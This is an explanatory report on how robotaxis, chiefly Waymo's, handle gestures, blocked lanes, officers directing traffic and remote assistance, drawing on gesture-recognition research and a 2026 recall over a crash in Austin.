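# How robotaxis handle social cues, blocked lanes and other non-standard road situations, and when they turn to remote human specialists

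## What a robotaxi is and how it drives

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver on board. The passenger orders one through an app, and the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car, takes them to their destination. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. The company began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

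SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which means the automation does all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions. A Level 3 car still needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over on request, and a Level 5 car, which would drive itself under all conditions, does not yet exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

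### Who runs robotaxis, and on what scale

Waymo has the largest service in the United States. In November 2026 it filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over officers' hand signals. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, which Rivers (2026) takes to be the whole driverless fleet in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a letter about an earlier recall in May, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), put the number at 3,791. If both figures cover every car, the fleet grew by about 700 vehicles, or 18%, in half a year. According to unnamed sources cited by the news site Semafor and relayed by Stumpf (2026) in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo planned to grow much faster, to 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

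The cars are concentrated in a few cities. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates from around the start of September: more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, with the rest spread over ten smaller markets. By December Waymo operated in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which draws on TechCrunch. The same article reports that paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week during 2026.

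California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles that Waymo's cars drive there carry no passenger, so a car that gets stuck may well have nobody inside to notice. Growth also brings the cars into stranger situations, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes vehicles that keep running into unexpected ones for which they have no set response.

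Tesla comes next, although its scale is harder to judge. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla vehicles, up from 739 a month earlier, and 1,297 Waymo vehicles in the Texas public register of automated vehicles on 11 November. Of the Tesla vehicles, 573 were Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. But the register lists the vehicles each company may run driverless in Texas. It doesn't record rides or whether a safety employee sits in the car, so the similar vehicle counts are poor evidence that the companies provide similar levels of service. By Tesla Mag's count, Tesla's service had reached eight cities.

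Amazon's Zoox is also expanding in American cities. The main Chinese operators are Baidu (as Apollo Go), Pony AI and WeRide, and they are now expanding beyond China. In August 2026, The Star reported that Uber and Pony AI would deploy 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. It is difficult to compare these companies with Waymo on crash rates as well as size. Of the companies in the American crash data that the IIHS researchers studied, only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, and outsiders can't calculate how often a company's cars crash without it.

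Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries, it reports a 95% reduction. The human benchmark excludes freeways. An independent IIHS analysis of about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, on a small sample, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones, which suggests that Waymo isn't avoiding collisions by braking hard and getting hit from behind instead.

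These numbers are good, but they only measure collisions. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such dashboards can serve as publicity and play down odd cases and embarrassing traffic jams. He seems right on that point, since a crash rate doesn't count a robotaxi that stands in the middle of a street for ten minutes without hitting anyone. The way a robotaxi drives helps explain why it can get stuck even though it seldom crashes.

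### The driving loop

An ADS drives by repeating the same series of steps many times a second. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate modules, each of which works on the output of the one before it.

The automated driving system (ADS) starts with data from sensors. Cameras capture colour and detail, such as the state of a traffic light. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and radar does so with radio waves, which also reveal how fast an object is approaching or receding. Many robotaxis also carry a detailed map, made in advance, of the lanes, kerbs, stop lines and signals along the route. The ADS can match sensor data against this map to work out its position to well within a lane's width. The map also shows the permanent features of the street before they come into view.

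The perception module identifies objects in the raw sensor data. If a cyclist is riding ahead, it groups the image patch and lidar points that belong to her, labels them as a cyclist, and adds a position, size and speed. The prediction module then estimates where she will go over the next few seconds. It usually outputs several possible paths. She will most likely ride straight on, but she may swing out to pass a parked car.

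The planner is the part of the ADS that chooses the car's path and speed. It has to find a path that avoids every other road user's predicted path by a safe margin, obeys traffic law and still makes progress towards the destination. In this case, it might hold back for a moment or give the cyclist more room than usual when passing. Control, the last step, converts the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. By then new sensor data has arrived, and if the cyclist has begun to swing out, the planner produces a different plan.

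Each module's results are somewhat uncertain, so the system tracks confidence measures, such as how likely it is that an object is a cyclist and that the cyclist will ride straight on. The car drives cautiously when confidence is low and may stop when it is very low.

The weak point of the chain is the information the modules pass to one another. Positions, labels and predicted paths suit a planner whose job is to avoid collisions, but they omit much of what a human driver would take from the same scene. For example, a module may correctly detect a pedestrian and pass on her position and speed, but not the fact that she is beckoning. Tandon and colleagues argue that the traditional design has no explicit place for an instruction from a person in the road, and that developers' training data also contains few examples of rare situations.

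Newer end-to-end systems merge these steps. In the purest version, a single neural network learns from a large body of recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path. Engineers don't have to decide beforehand which facts the perception stage should pass on, so in principle the network can use a beckoning arm without anyone having defined a category for it. Whether it does depends on how often such arms appear in its training data and what the cars in those recordings did next. Mistakes are harder to trace, though. In a modular system, engineers can check whether a cyclist was missing from the list of detected objects. A single network produces no such list unless its designers build one in, and designs that keep some intermediate outputs for this reason fall between the two. Tandon and colleagues say only that end-to-end approaches "are beginning to challenge" the modular design.

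### Where the car may drive, and what happens when it cannot go on

The "certain conditions" of Level 4 are called the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, hours and speeds for which an ADS is meant to drive. California's regulations define it similarly, by area, road type, speed range, environmental conditions and any other limits. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission in January, describes a domain that covers all types of road including freeways, all speed limits, all hours, rain and fog. The one general exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The company may tighten these limits for some or all of its cars at any time.

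Regulators can also tighten a robotaxi's ODD. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, and that the company then stopped driving on freeways throughout the country. The cars' sensors had not changed that week. An ODD depends on permission as well as engineering, so it can shrink much faster than anyone can rewrite the software.

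If a car meets conditions outside its limits or develops a fault, it has to end the trip safely by itself. The minimal risk condition is the stopped state to which an ADS brings the car when the trip cannot or should not continue. Typically the car slows down, pulls over to the kerb, stops and switches on its hazard lights. A stopped car can hardly run into anything, and stopping is probably the best possible response to a failed sensor or a sudden blizzard.

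The reasoning holds only if everybody else can get around a stationary car. Tandon and colleagues collect cases in which other drivers could not. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, for instance, several robotaxis pulled over as a safety response, and some stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Stopping lowered the cars' own risk but shifted some of that risk to the drivers who had to get past them.

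Before abandoning a trip, a robotaxi may be able to get help from a person elsewhere, through either remote assistance or remote driving. In remote assistance, the person gives advice, which the ADS may use or reject while it keeps driving the car. For example, a remote specialist (companies also say fleet response agent, remote assistance agent or tactician) might confirm that a road is closed, and the planner would then look for another route. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the car.

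A poor connection affects remote driving and remote advice differently. If the video reaches a remote driver half a second late, the car brakes half a second late. If advice arrives half a second late, the car usually just waits half a second longer, because the ADS is still monitoring the road and can keep the car stopped despite the advice. Everyday language doesn't clearly distinguish the two jobs. Stumpf, for example, writes that Waymo's expansion will require cars and "teleoperators," a word that could describe either.

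### Situations that the rules do not settle

In this report, a non-standard situation is one in which the map, the signs and the usual rules are not enough to decide what to do. For example, a police officer may wave traffic through a red light, roadworks may have moved the lanes since the map was last updated, or two cars may meet in a street with room for only one. These situations are not necessarily dangerous, and human drivers deal with most of them in seconds.

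Non-standard road situations are different from conditions outside the ODD. Heavy snow is outside Waymo's ODD, and the correct response is specified in advance: the car should not be driving in it. A double-parked lorry on a dry afternoon is within the ODD, so the car is allowed to continue but has no rule for how to do so. The minimal risk condition doesn't help much either, since a car that stops behind the lorry becomes a second obstacle.

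Suppose a robotaxi is carrying one passenger along a city street with two lanes in its direction, in dry weather and good light. Ahead, a parked van blocks its lane, and there is no sign of anyone coming to move the van. The robotaxi has to enter the next lane to get past, so it slows down and signals. A driver in that lane draws level with the robotaxi, stops, and raises a hand.

The robotaxi has detected the van and the other car, and its map shows a lane line that it may cross. A car changing lanes normally gives way to traffic already in the lane it wants to enter, but here the driver with priority has stopped. The driver's raised hand may be an offer of the space in front of the stopped car, a request to stay put for a moment, or a greeting to somebody on the pavement. Motion alone is little help in predicting what the driver will do, because a stationary car may remain where it is or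 set off at any moment. If the robotaxi and the driver wait for each other, both lanes stay blocked, and if both take the gap at once, they collide.

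## How drivers and pedestrians signal to one another

To get past the van, the robotaxi has to use the lane space that the driver beside it has left empty. Traffic law doesn't cover what should happen when a driver with priority stops. People settle such cases among themselves, mostly without noticing.

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) reviews research on these meetings from road safety, psychology, sociology and game theory, and finds that the fields lacked a common vocabulary. The vocabulary it proposes starts from the "space-sharing conflict", a situation from which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy "the same region of space at the same time in the near future". An interaction is a situation in which the behaviour of at least two road users appears to respond to such a conflict. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb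 while a driver passes without slowing or looking, this isn't an interaction, because only the pedestrian has adapted. The van example is an interaction, because the robotaxi slowed and signalled and the driver stopped.

Whether a conflict exists depends on the observer. If a pedestrian walks towards the road looking at her phone, an approaching driver sees a conflict and she sees none, while a bystander who thinks the pedestrian has noticed the car may be unsure. For each observer, the conflict ends when they stop believing that the driver and pedestrian are heading for the same space, either because someone has changed course or because the observer has learned more about another person's intentions. A robotaxi beside a stopped car can therefore make progress towards resolving a conflict by moving or by finding out what the car's driver intends to do.

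### Movement and gesture

Markkula and colleagues define implicit communication as behaviour that affects a road user's own movement or perception and can also signal something to someone else. For example, a driver who brakes early for a pedestrian slows the car and also shows that she will give way. Explicit communication, such as waving, nodding, flashing the headlights or sounding the horn, signals something to others without affecting the road user's own movement or perception.

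Neither definition requires intent. A driver who slows down to read a street sign gives the same cue as one who slows down to give way, and a pedestrian at the kerb may well step out. Creeping forward at a junction is just as easy to misread, because the driver may be trying to see past a parked car, to move into a gap in traffic, or both.

*Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how drivers combine a handful of elements (gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping) to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. For example, a driver who slows to let a gap open is making an offer, and another who drifts towards the lane line is accepting it. Only indicating is explicit in the sense above. The other elements are ways of driving, and a car can't avoid them, because even a stationary car has a position and a speed of zero.

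The table gives examples of informal signals from the studies that Markkula and colleagues reviewed.

| Signal | Kind | Purposes that researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Implicit | Giving way |
| Speeding up, or holding speed and line | Implicit | Going first |
| Following closely | Implicit | Asking a slower driver ahead to speed up or make room |
| Placing a foot on the road | Implicit | Asking to cross |
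| Leaning forward and starting to walk | Implicit | Accepting an offer to cross |
| Flashing headlights | Explicit | Giving way; going first; asking a slower driver ahead to move |
| Open hand, palm up | Explicit | Giving way |
| Raised hand | Explicit | Thanks |
| Hazard lights | Explicit | Thanks |

### How often people gesture, and what it changes

Most encounters between drivers and pedestrians involve no explicit gesture. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026), a paper on the automatic recognition of pedestrians' gestures, cites a 2018 study by Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, *Understanding Pedestrian Behavior in Complex Traffic Scenes*. In that study, pedestrians gave some small sign before crossing almost 90% of the time, such as turning their head or eyes towards the traffic, but fewer than 2% used an explicit gesture.

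Observers in the UK, Germany and Greece reached a similar result. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan, Giles and colleagues, 2021) reports that drivers seldom honked, flashed their lights or waved, and that pedestrians seldom waved either. Pedestrians questioned after crossing were more likely to go by the vehicle's behaviour than by signals from its driver. This makes sense because braking is visible from further away than a hand behind a windscreen, and it is better evidence that the driver will give way, since the car is already slowing down.

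Still, gestures can influence drivers. In Qatar, drivers yielded 2.8 times as often when a pedestrian gestured towards them, according to an often-quoted figure that Mahdi and colleagues repeat. The figure comes from Almukdad, Muley and colleagues (2023), *Assessment of different pedestrian communication strategies for improving driver behavior*. Men and women working with the researchers tried four gestures at marked crosswalks on right-turn lanes, by day and by night, at three locations. Of the 5,419 drivers observed, 13.84% yielded. At such a low overall rate, a gesture could multiply yielding by 2.8 and well over half of drivers would still not yield. It would also be unwise to apply the multiplier to San Francisco, because it comes from one country and one type of crossing, where drivers rarely stopped.

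*Gesture Matters* also cites a 2021 virtual reality study by Epke, Kooijman and de Winter, in which pedestrians used gestures in 70% of their interactions with automated vehicles. This seems to contradict the 2%, but participants in a virtual reality study about gestures are probably readier to wave than people on their way to work. The study shows that pedestrians are willing to gesture at a self-driving car, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in the street.

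Mahdi and colleagues, again citing Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, argue that gestures matter most in a deadlock. While both parties are moving, each can read the other's speed and adjust. Once both have stopped, if no rule determines who goes first, somebody has to wave, nod or begin to move. Observations at a railway station car park, described on the University of Leeds' *interACT* project page, offer a little support. Explicit signals were marginally more common at lower speeds there, but moving slowly through a car park is not the same situation as a deadlock.

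A robotaxi could handle nearly every encounter with pedestrians and other drivers well without understanding a single gesture, yet still get stuck in the few that require it. Waymo's fleet is large enough that even rare events happen daily.

Most of this evidence concerns pedestrians, but the person beside the robotaxi is a driver. *Communication between drivers in a road bottleneck scenario* examines a case closer to the robotaxi's, in which a road narrows from both sides and two drivers must negotiate who goes through first. According to the paper, researchers had studied this situation very little.

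### How people misread self-driving cars

"The Halting Problem" (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines how self-driving cars behave among other road users. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), the study used 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, filmed by enthusiasts trying out the cars. The researchers examined short sequences in detail to see where interactions broke down, and the most common problem involved yielding.

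In one video, a self-driving car slows as it approaches a family of four standing at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family finally begins to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is self-driving.

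The family's mistake was understandable. When a human driver slows, ignores a pedestrian's wave to go ahead and then stays stopped for 11 seconds, the driver is letting the pedestrian cross first. The robotaxi's software probably stopped the car because people were close to the road, and started it again based on a calculation unrelated to the wave. Each movement was reasonable as a way of avoiding a collision, but together they signalled that the family could cross, and the car then set off when they were already in the road.

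Stops are especially easy to misread in this way because drivers stop for many reasons. *Walking with Robots* (2026) notes that it is often unclear why a self-driving car has stopped, and therefore whether it is yielding to anyone. Some cars appeared to wait for another car, then moved off just as the other one did. Researchers have since seen the same thing with robots in public places.

The study shows how such misunderstandings arise, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because its 70 videos are of rides that people found interesting enough to upload. The footage is also from 2023 or earlier, which is old for this technology.

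More recent observations suggest that the problem persists in newer cars. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown reports on filming self-driving vehicles in the United States. At four-way stops, the cars wait a very long time before going. Sometimes they start at the same moment as another car and stop again, which leaves the other driver unsure whether to try a second time. Brown attributes these problems to timing. Human drivers notice when a car slows slightly or rolls forward a little, and they respond almost at once. If the response comes two seconds later, the other driver may already have given up waiting for it.

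Hannah Pelikan, who rode and filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same project, disagrees that a vehicle can harmlessly stop whenever it is uncertain. She says that human interaction has no "time-out mode" and that other people will react to the stop whatever caused it. She wants vehicles to notice when somebody is making room for them and then accelerate promptly.

Waymo's cars may already have adopted a firmer driving style. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025) describes two of them changing lanes at the same time in a San Francisco tunnel, in front of a driver who had never seen anyone switch lanes there. For years the cars had been unusually polite. Firmer driving should make it easier to predict what a car will do, and it may reduce the hesitation that Brown filmed. But it doesn't help the car interpret other people's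 signals, so a car can still pull out decisively after misreading someone's wave.

### What a driverless car can send back

Markkula and colleagues borrow from linguistics the idea that an exchange in traffic has two parts. One road user makes a request or an offer, and the other accepts or rejects it. A human driver may answer another with a nod, a wave or a glance.

A robotaxi can't gesture, use facial expressions or make eye contact. The lack of eye contact matters because drivers and pedestrians use a glance to show that they have seen each other before either has decided what to do. Cameras and lidar don't usually turn towards what they are detecting, as Markkula and colleagues point out, so someone standing in front of the car can't tell from them whether it has noticed her. The car has to rely on its indicators, headlights, hazard lights and horn, and above all on the way it moves.

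Several research groups have tried to replace a human driver's signals with an external human-machine interface (eHMI), a display on the outside of the vehicle that may show text, a symbol or a pattern of lights. The virtual reality trial in *eHMI for All* (2026) used an LED strip, with participants acting as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers turning left. The experimenters told them beforehand that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross, an explanation that people meeting such a car on the street would not have had.

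The results of these trials are mixed. In the studies that Markkula and colleagues reviewed, participants often liked the displays, particularly in situations that required negotiation. But pedestrians also seemed to read the intentions of automated vehicles much as they read those of ordinary cars, which limits what a display can add. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), which includes a later review of trials, finds that displays can help pedestrians understand that a vehicle is yielding, especially when it is moving slowly or its intention is otherwise hard to see. In the paper's own experiment, the display improved the interaction for some pedestrians but may also have distracted them.

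No single moment for switching on the display would suit every pedestrian. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that some pedestrians start looking at the windscreen when the vehicle is about 25 metres away, while others wanted the information sooner.

*Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking in virtual reality to investigate how displays on cars interfere with pedestrians' behaviour on streets with several lanes. A light on one car can signal that it will wait, but not whether a car coming up in the next lane will. A pedestrian who keeps watching the light may therefore be worse off than with no display.

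Much of this research takes place in virtual reality and studies pedestrians, so it is hard to say how much a display would help the robotaxi behind the van. If the robotaxi's plan was to wait, a light meaning "you first" might persuade the driver to move on, provided the driver understood it and the robotaxi then stayed where it was. A display would not help the robotaxi interpret the driver's hand gesture.

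### What the raised hand could mean

The same informal signal can have opposite meanings, so a fixed list of signals and their meanings would not be enough to interpret them. According to Markkula and colleagues, drivers flash their headlights to give way, to announce that they will go first, and to tell a slower driver ahead to move. All three uses appear in a single study, by Portouli, Nathanael and Marmaras (2014), so differences between countries can't fully explain the variation. Drivers usually work out the meaning from how the other car is moving. A driver who flashes and slows down is probably giving way, while one who flashes and keeps their speed is probably coming through. Markkula and colleagues cite research that found that wrongly assuming another driver will yield was a key factor in fatal crashes at intersections.

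Mahdi and colleagues note that gestures vary between regions and cultures, although some are widespread. For example, a bent-arm signal for "stop" in Beijing closely resembles one that other researchers recorded. A company that brings its cars to a new city can't assume that gestures will mean the same thing there.

Even in one place, small differences in a gesture can change its meaning. In Mahdi and colleagues' list of pedestrian gestures, a hand raised overhead is a request for a driver to stop, a hand raised to head level is a thank-you or a greeting, and an arm swung from side to side means the pedestrian is giving way. A driver beside the robotaxi is sitting under a roof, so they can't raise a hand overhead and have little room to swing an arm. Seen from outside, the driver's gestures would look much more alike than a pedestrian's.

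When a driver who has priority stops and makes a hand gesture to a robotaxi, the gesture could mean "go ahead". Stopping is the strongest evidence for this, because it gives up the driver's priority. The gesture could also mean "wait", perhaps because the driver has seen a cyclist coming up behind or is about to turn. Or the driver could be thanking the robotaxi for holding back and be about to set off, closing the gap. An offer and a thank-you may look almost identical through a windscreen, but the robotaxi should go only if the gesture is an offer.

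Finally, the driver may not be addressing the robotaxi at all. A greeting to a friend on the pavement would be harmless, though it wouldn't indicate who should go first. A wave to a pedestrian would be more serious, because the driver may have stopped to let them cross. The pedestrian would then be about to walk into the empty space in front of the car, and the van may be hiding them from the robotaxi.

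A human driver in the robotaxi's place would probably check the other driver's face and gaze and the road in front of the other car, then wait a moment to see whether the hand moved again. She might also edge forward and watch how the other driver responded. If the other driver stayed put and waved again, she would go.

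## How a robotaxi reads gestures and obeys people directing traffic

To read a gesture, a robotaxi usually finds the person in its sensor data, estimates the position of their limbs, tracks the limbs over time and assigns the movement to a category such as "stop" or "go". It then has to decide whether the person is addressing this car and has the authority to direct traffic, and give the planner a result it can act on. An end-to-end network has to solve the same problems, though it may not have separate stages for them.

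### From an image to a gesture

The perception module first has to detect the person. This is easiest when a pedestrian is standing in the open, and harder when the person is far away, half hidden behind a van or sitting inside a car. In the last case, the system may detect the vehicle but not treat its driver as a separate person. If the detector misses someone, the later steps cannot interpret that person's gestures.

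Next, a pose estimator, a neural network trained on labelled pictures of people, marks the joints of the body. Mahdi and colleagues tested this approach on videos of pedestrians, using an estimator that marks 17 points in every frame, from the nose and eyes down to the ankles. The points on the arms stop at the wrists, so an open palm and a closed fist produce the same points, and a thumbs-up shows up only as a forearm at chest height.

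These points are pixel positions, which change when the person comes closer or the camera turns. To remove that effect, the researchers measure every point from the middle of the hips and divide by the size of the torso:

p̂ = (p − c) / s

Here p is the position of a point in the image, c is the midpoint between the hips, and s is the average of the four shoulder-to-hip distances. If a wrist is 120 pixels above the hips and the torso measures 60 pixels, the wrist's normalised height is 2. If the person stands twice as far away in the same pose, the distances shrink to 60 and 30 pixels, and the normalised height is still 2. The researchers chose the torso because its size rarely changes when people gesture, whereas a raised arm can alter a measurement of total height. But the method only works when the hips are visible, and a car door hides a driver's hips.

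A single frame can't show whether a raised hand is still or waving, so the system has to link the poses from frame to frame. Mahdi and colleagues summarise each clip in 76 numbers, 71 of which describe position, such as the average and maximum position of each point. The other five are the speed and acceleration of each hand and the ratio between the two speeds. On a real street, when a lorry or another pedestrian passes in front of the person, the system may lose track of them or start following somebody else's arms.

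In the last step of the experiment, the researchers classified 180 clips: 53 of "stop", 28 of "go", 48 of thanks or greetings, and 51 with no gesture. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. It classified 83.33% of clips correctly using position alone, 66.67% using movement alone, and 87% using both.

From position alone, the classifier recognised every clip without a gesture and 88% of the "go" clips, but it had most trouble with "stop", because people hold their hands in almost the same place to thank or greet someone. An accuracy score counts both kinds of confusion equally, although a car that mistakes thanks for "stop" waits unnecessarily, while one that mistakes "stop" for thanks may drive at the person signalling.

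The 87% is also a rough figure, and probably higher than a robotaxi would achieve on the street. The 88% for "go" could mean seven correct clips out of eight, so the whole test may have used only a few dozen clips. The researchers used videos already cropped to one person and removed the frames before and after the gesture. A robotaxi's cameras record a whole street continuously, and its software has to work out when an arm movement has become a gesture.

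### Working out whom a gesture addresses

Even a correct gesture label is of little use if the person was signaling to somebody else. People near a road also raise their hands without signaling to anyone, for example to adjust a hat or hold a phone. Gaze, body direction and position in the road all help to show whom a gesture is for. But a classifier that works on a cropped skeleton has no information about the surrounding street, so it can't identify who else the gesture might be meant for.

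A vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video in words, can use the whole scene. In *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition*, Tran, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined how one handles gestures in ordinary traffic. They used videos from JAAD, a public collection of 346 short videos of pedestrians and vehicles. They chose the only 23 that contain an explicit gesture towards the vehicle, 23 in which pedestrians look at the vehicle without gesturing, and 23 in which they do neither.

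The researchers ran GPT-4o in January 2025, although the paper calls the model GPT-4V. The model received 50 still frames from each gesture video and 10 from each of the others. It had to rate each video 0 for no gesture towards the vehicle, 0.5 for an uncertain case or 1 for a clear gesture, and give its reasons. The researchers asked three times in different words and took the majority answer.

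The answer was wrong or uncertain for 21 of the 23 gesture videos. One of the researchers reviewed those 21 and found that 16 showed small, quick gestures, such as a hand raised near the waist or a wave from someone carrying shopping. The other five had clearer gestures, including a hand above shoulder height and open palms with the fingers spread. One gesture was labelled as a nod, but the researcher could not find it even after repeated viewing, so labelling errors may explain a little of the poor result.

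The model was wrong or uncertain about 26 of the 46 videos without a gesture, and in most of those it was uncertain. In 24 of those 26, its stated reasons included the pedestrian's closeness to the vehicle, a look towards it or a deliberate path across the road. Human drivers use the same clues to work out whom someone is addressing, but the clues show only that the pedestrian and the car are interacting, which is true of almost anyone crossing the road.

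The study should be read as a search for causes of error, as Tran and colleagues intended, and not as a benchmark. The model only had to notice a gesture and judge whether it was directed at the vehicle, not tell "stop" from "go". Its explanations are weaker evidence than its answers, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation behind it. Newer models may do much better.

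Tran and colleagues also describe a test by Bossen and colleagues of models that can run on a computer in the car, including VideoLLaMA2, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2. Bossen and colleagues didn't train the models for the task. They tested them on two datasets, Acted Traffic Gestures and Instructive Traffic Gestures In-the-Wild, which cover staged and real scenes. Some of the models could interpret traffic gestures, but none was accurate or robust enough to rely on. The test left out GPT-4o because it needs an internet connection. That restriction is sensible because a car at a junction can't wait for a lost signal to return before deciding whether an officer has told it to stop.

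### What the tests leave open about the companies' cars

None of these experiments tested a robotaxi company's software. Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, and can watch a person for many seconds while approaching. The company can also train its software on its own recordings of officers and pedestrians. The researchers used ordinary video, small datasets and, in the vision-language tests, models that hadn't been trained for the task. Waymo's recognition is probably a good deal better than these results, but how much better can't be estimated from these tests.

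Waymo's statements about its recall over manual traffic control describe the company's process and aims, but include no figure for how often a car misreads an officer. A spokesperson said in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* that such recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". Waymo also says that the update improves how its cars handle intersections where people direct traffic.

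According to accounts of the crash behind that recall, the car recognised the officer's signal to stop and did so, but went wrong afterwards. The research tests don't cover that later stage because they end once a model has identified or detected the gesture.

### Who may direct traffic

Unlike a passer-by, a police officer can overrule a red light. The people with such powers vary from place to place, but they commonly include police, firefighters, school crossing guards and the workers who control traffic at roadworks.

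A gesture alone is poor evidence that someone has the authority to direct traffic. Mahdi and colleagues note that some of the signals Chinese traffic police use for "stop" and "move straight" resemble common pedestrian gestures. They also describe an existing dataset of traffic police gestures and another of simulated pedestrian gestures. Training a classifier on only one of these would not require it to distinguish officers from pedestrians.

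The system therefore needs other clues, such as a uniform, a reflective vest, a position in the middle of the junction, a police car with flashing lights nearby, or other drivers following the person's directions. Any of these can be misleading. For example, cyclists and delivery workers also wear reflective vests, and an officer who comes across a crash may be in plain clothes.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person who waves the car through a red light isn't a police officer. If a robotaxi obeyed everyone, a prankster could send it into cross-traffic. But ignoring anyone without a uniform would also cause problems. If a storm knocks out the traffic lights, a local resident may step into the junction and direct traffic competently, and a robotaxi that ignored her would be the only vehicle not following her directions.

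It makes sense for a robotaxi to require less evidence to obey a "stop" gesture than a "go" gesture. Stopping for a stranger usually delays the car by only a few seconds, and the stranger may have seen a child or a fallen cable that the car hasn't detected. Going through a red light on someone's instructions removes a protection, so the car should have strong evidence that the person has authority and still check for itself that the way is clear.

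Even so, if a robotaxi waited indefinitely for anyone who raised a hand, a stranger could trap a passenger in the street by standing in front of the car. The car should therefore obey a stranger's "stop" for less time than an officer's, or ask a remote specialist for advice.

Hogan also asks what a robotaxi should do if a genuine police officer directs it along a route that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The officer has the authority to give the order, but following it would take the car outside its operational design domain.

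### Commands that hold until released

The ADS has to translate a gesture into limits on where and when the planner may move the car. An officer's "stop" can become a barrier at the stop line, and a "go" can remove the barrier created by a red light, though the car must still avoid collisions. The table outlines how this could work and what should end each instruction.

| Signal | Effect on the planner | What ends it |
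|---|---|---|
| Officer signals "stop" | The car may not cross the stop line | An officer signals "go", or police stop directing traffic there |
| Officer signals "go" at a red light | The red light no longer holds the car, which still yields to anything in its path | The car clears the junction, or an officer signals "stop" |
| School bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm | The car may not pass the bus | The bus switches off the lights and retracts the arm |
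| Another driver waves | No obligation; the wave is evidence of what the driver may do | The driver moves or signals something else |

The right-hand column matters because a command usually outlasts the gesture. An officer may raise a hand for two seconds and expect traffic to wait for two minutes. The driving loop repeats many times a second, and if it considered only the gestures visible at that moment, the robotaxi would stop following the order as soon as the officer lowered the arm. So the ADS has to remember the command and have a rule for what can cancel it, and an empty junction should not be enough to do so.

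Waymo's recall 26E087 came from a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises the company's account. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. Once the intersection looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

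According to Waymo's analysis, as reported in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the ADS did not adequately retain the officer's command while the officer was temporarily out of view. Waymo identified no other collision linked to the error.

A crash report that Waymo submitted that month probably describes the same event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces it, with the day and street names blanked out. At 10:01 a.m. in Austin, a Waymo car heading west reached an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. It stopped, then drove straight on after the cross-traffic cleared. One of the officers then directed a passenger car into the intersection from the robotaxi's right. The robotaxi slowed to yield, but the two cars' front corners collided. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, and tow trucks took both vehicles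 away.

The May narrative includes the robotaxi's stop but omits the officer's command to stop. Read alone, it could describe an ordinary misjudgement at a junction. According to the recall account, however, the car disobeyed a command it had already recognised. The first version of a crash report may lack the fact that explains the crash, so anyone who studies robotaxis through these reports has reason to be careful.

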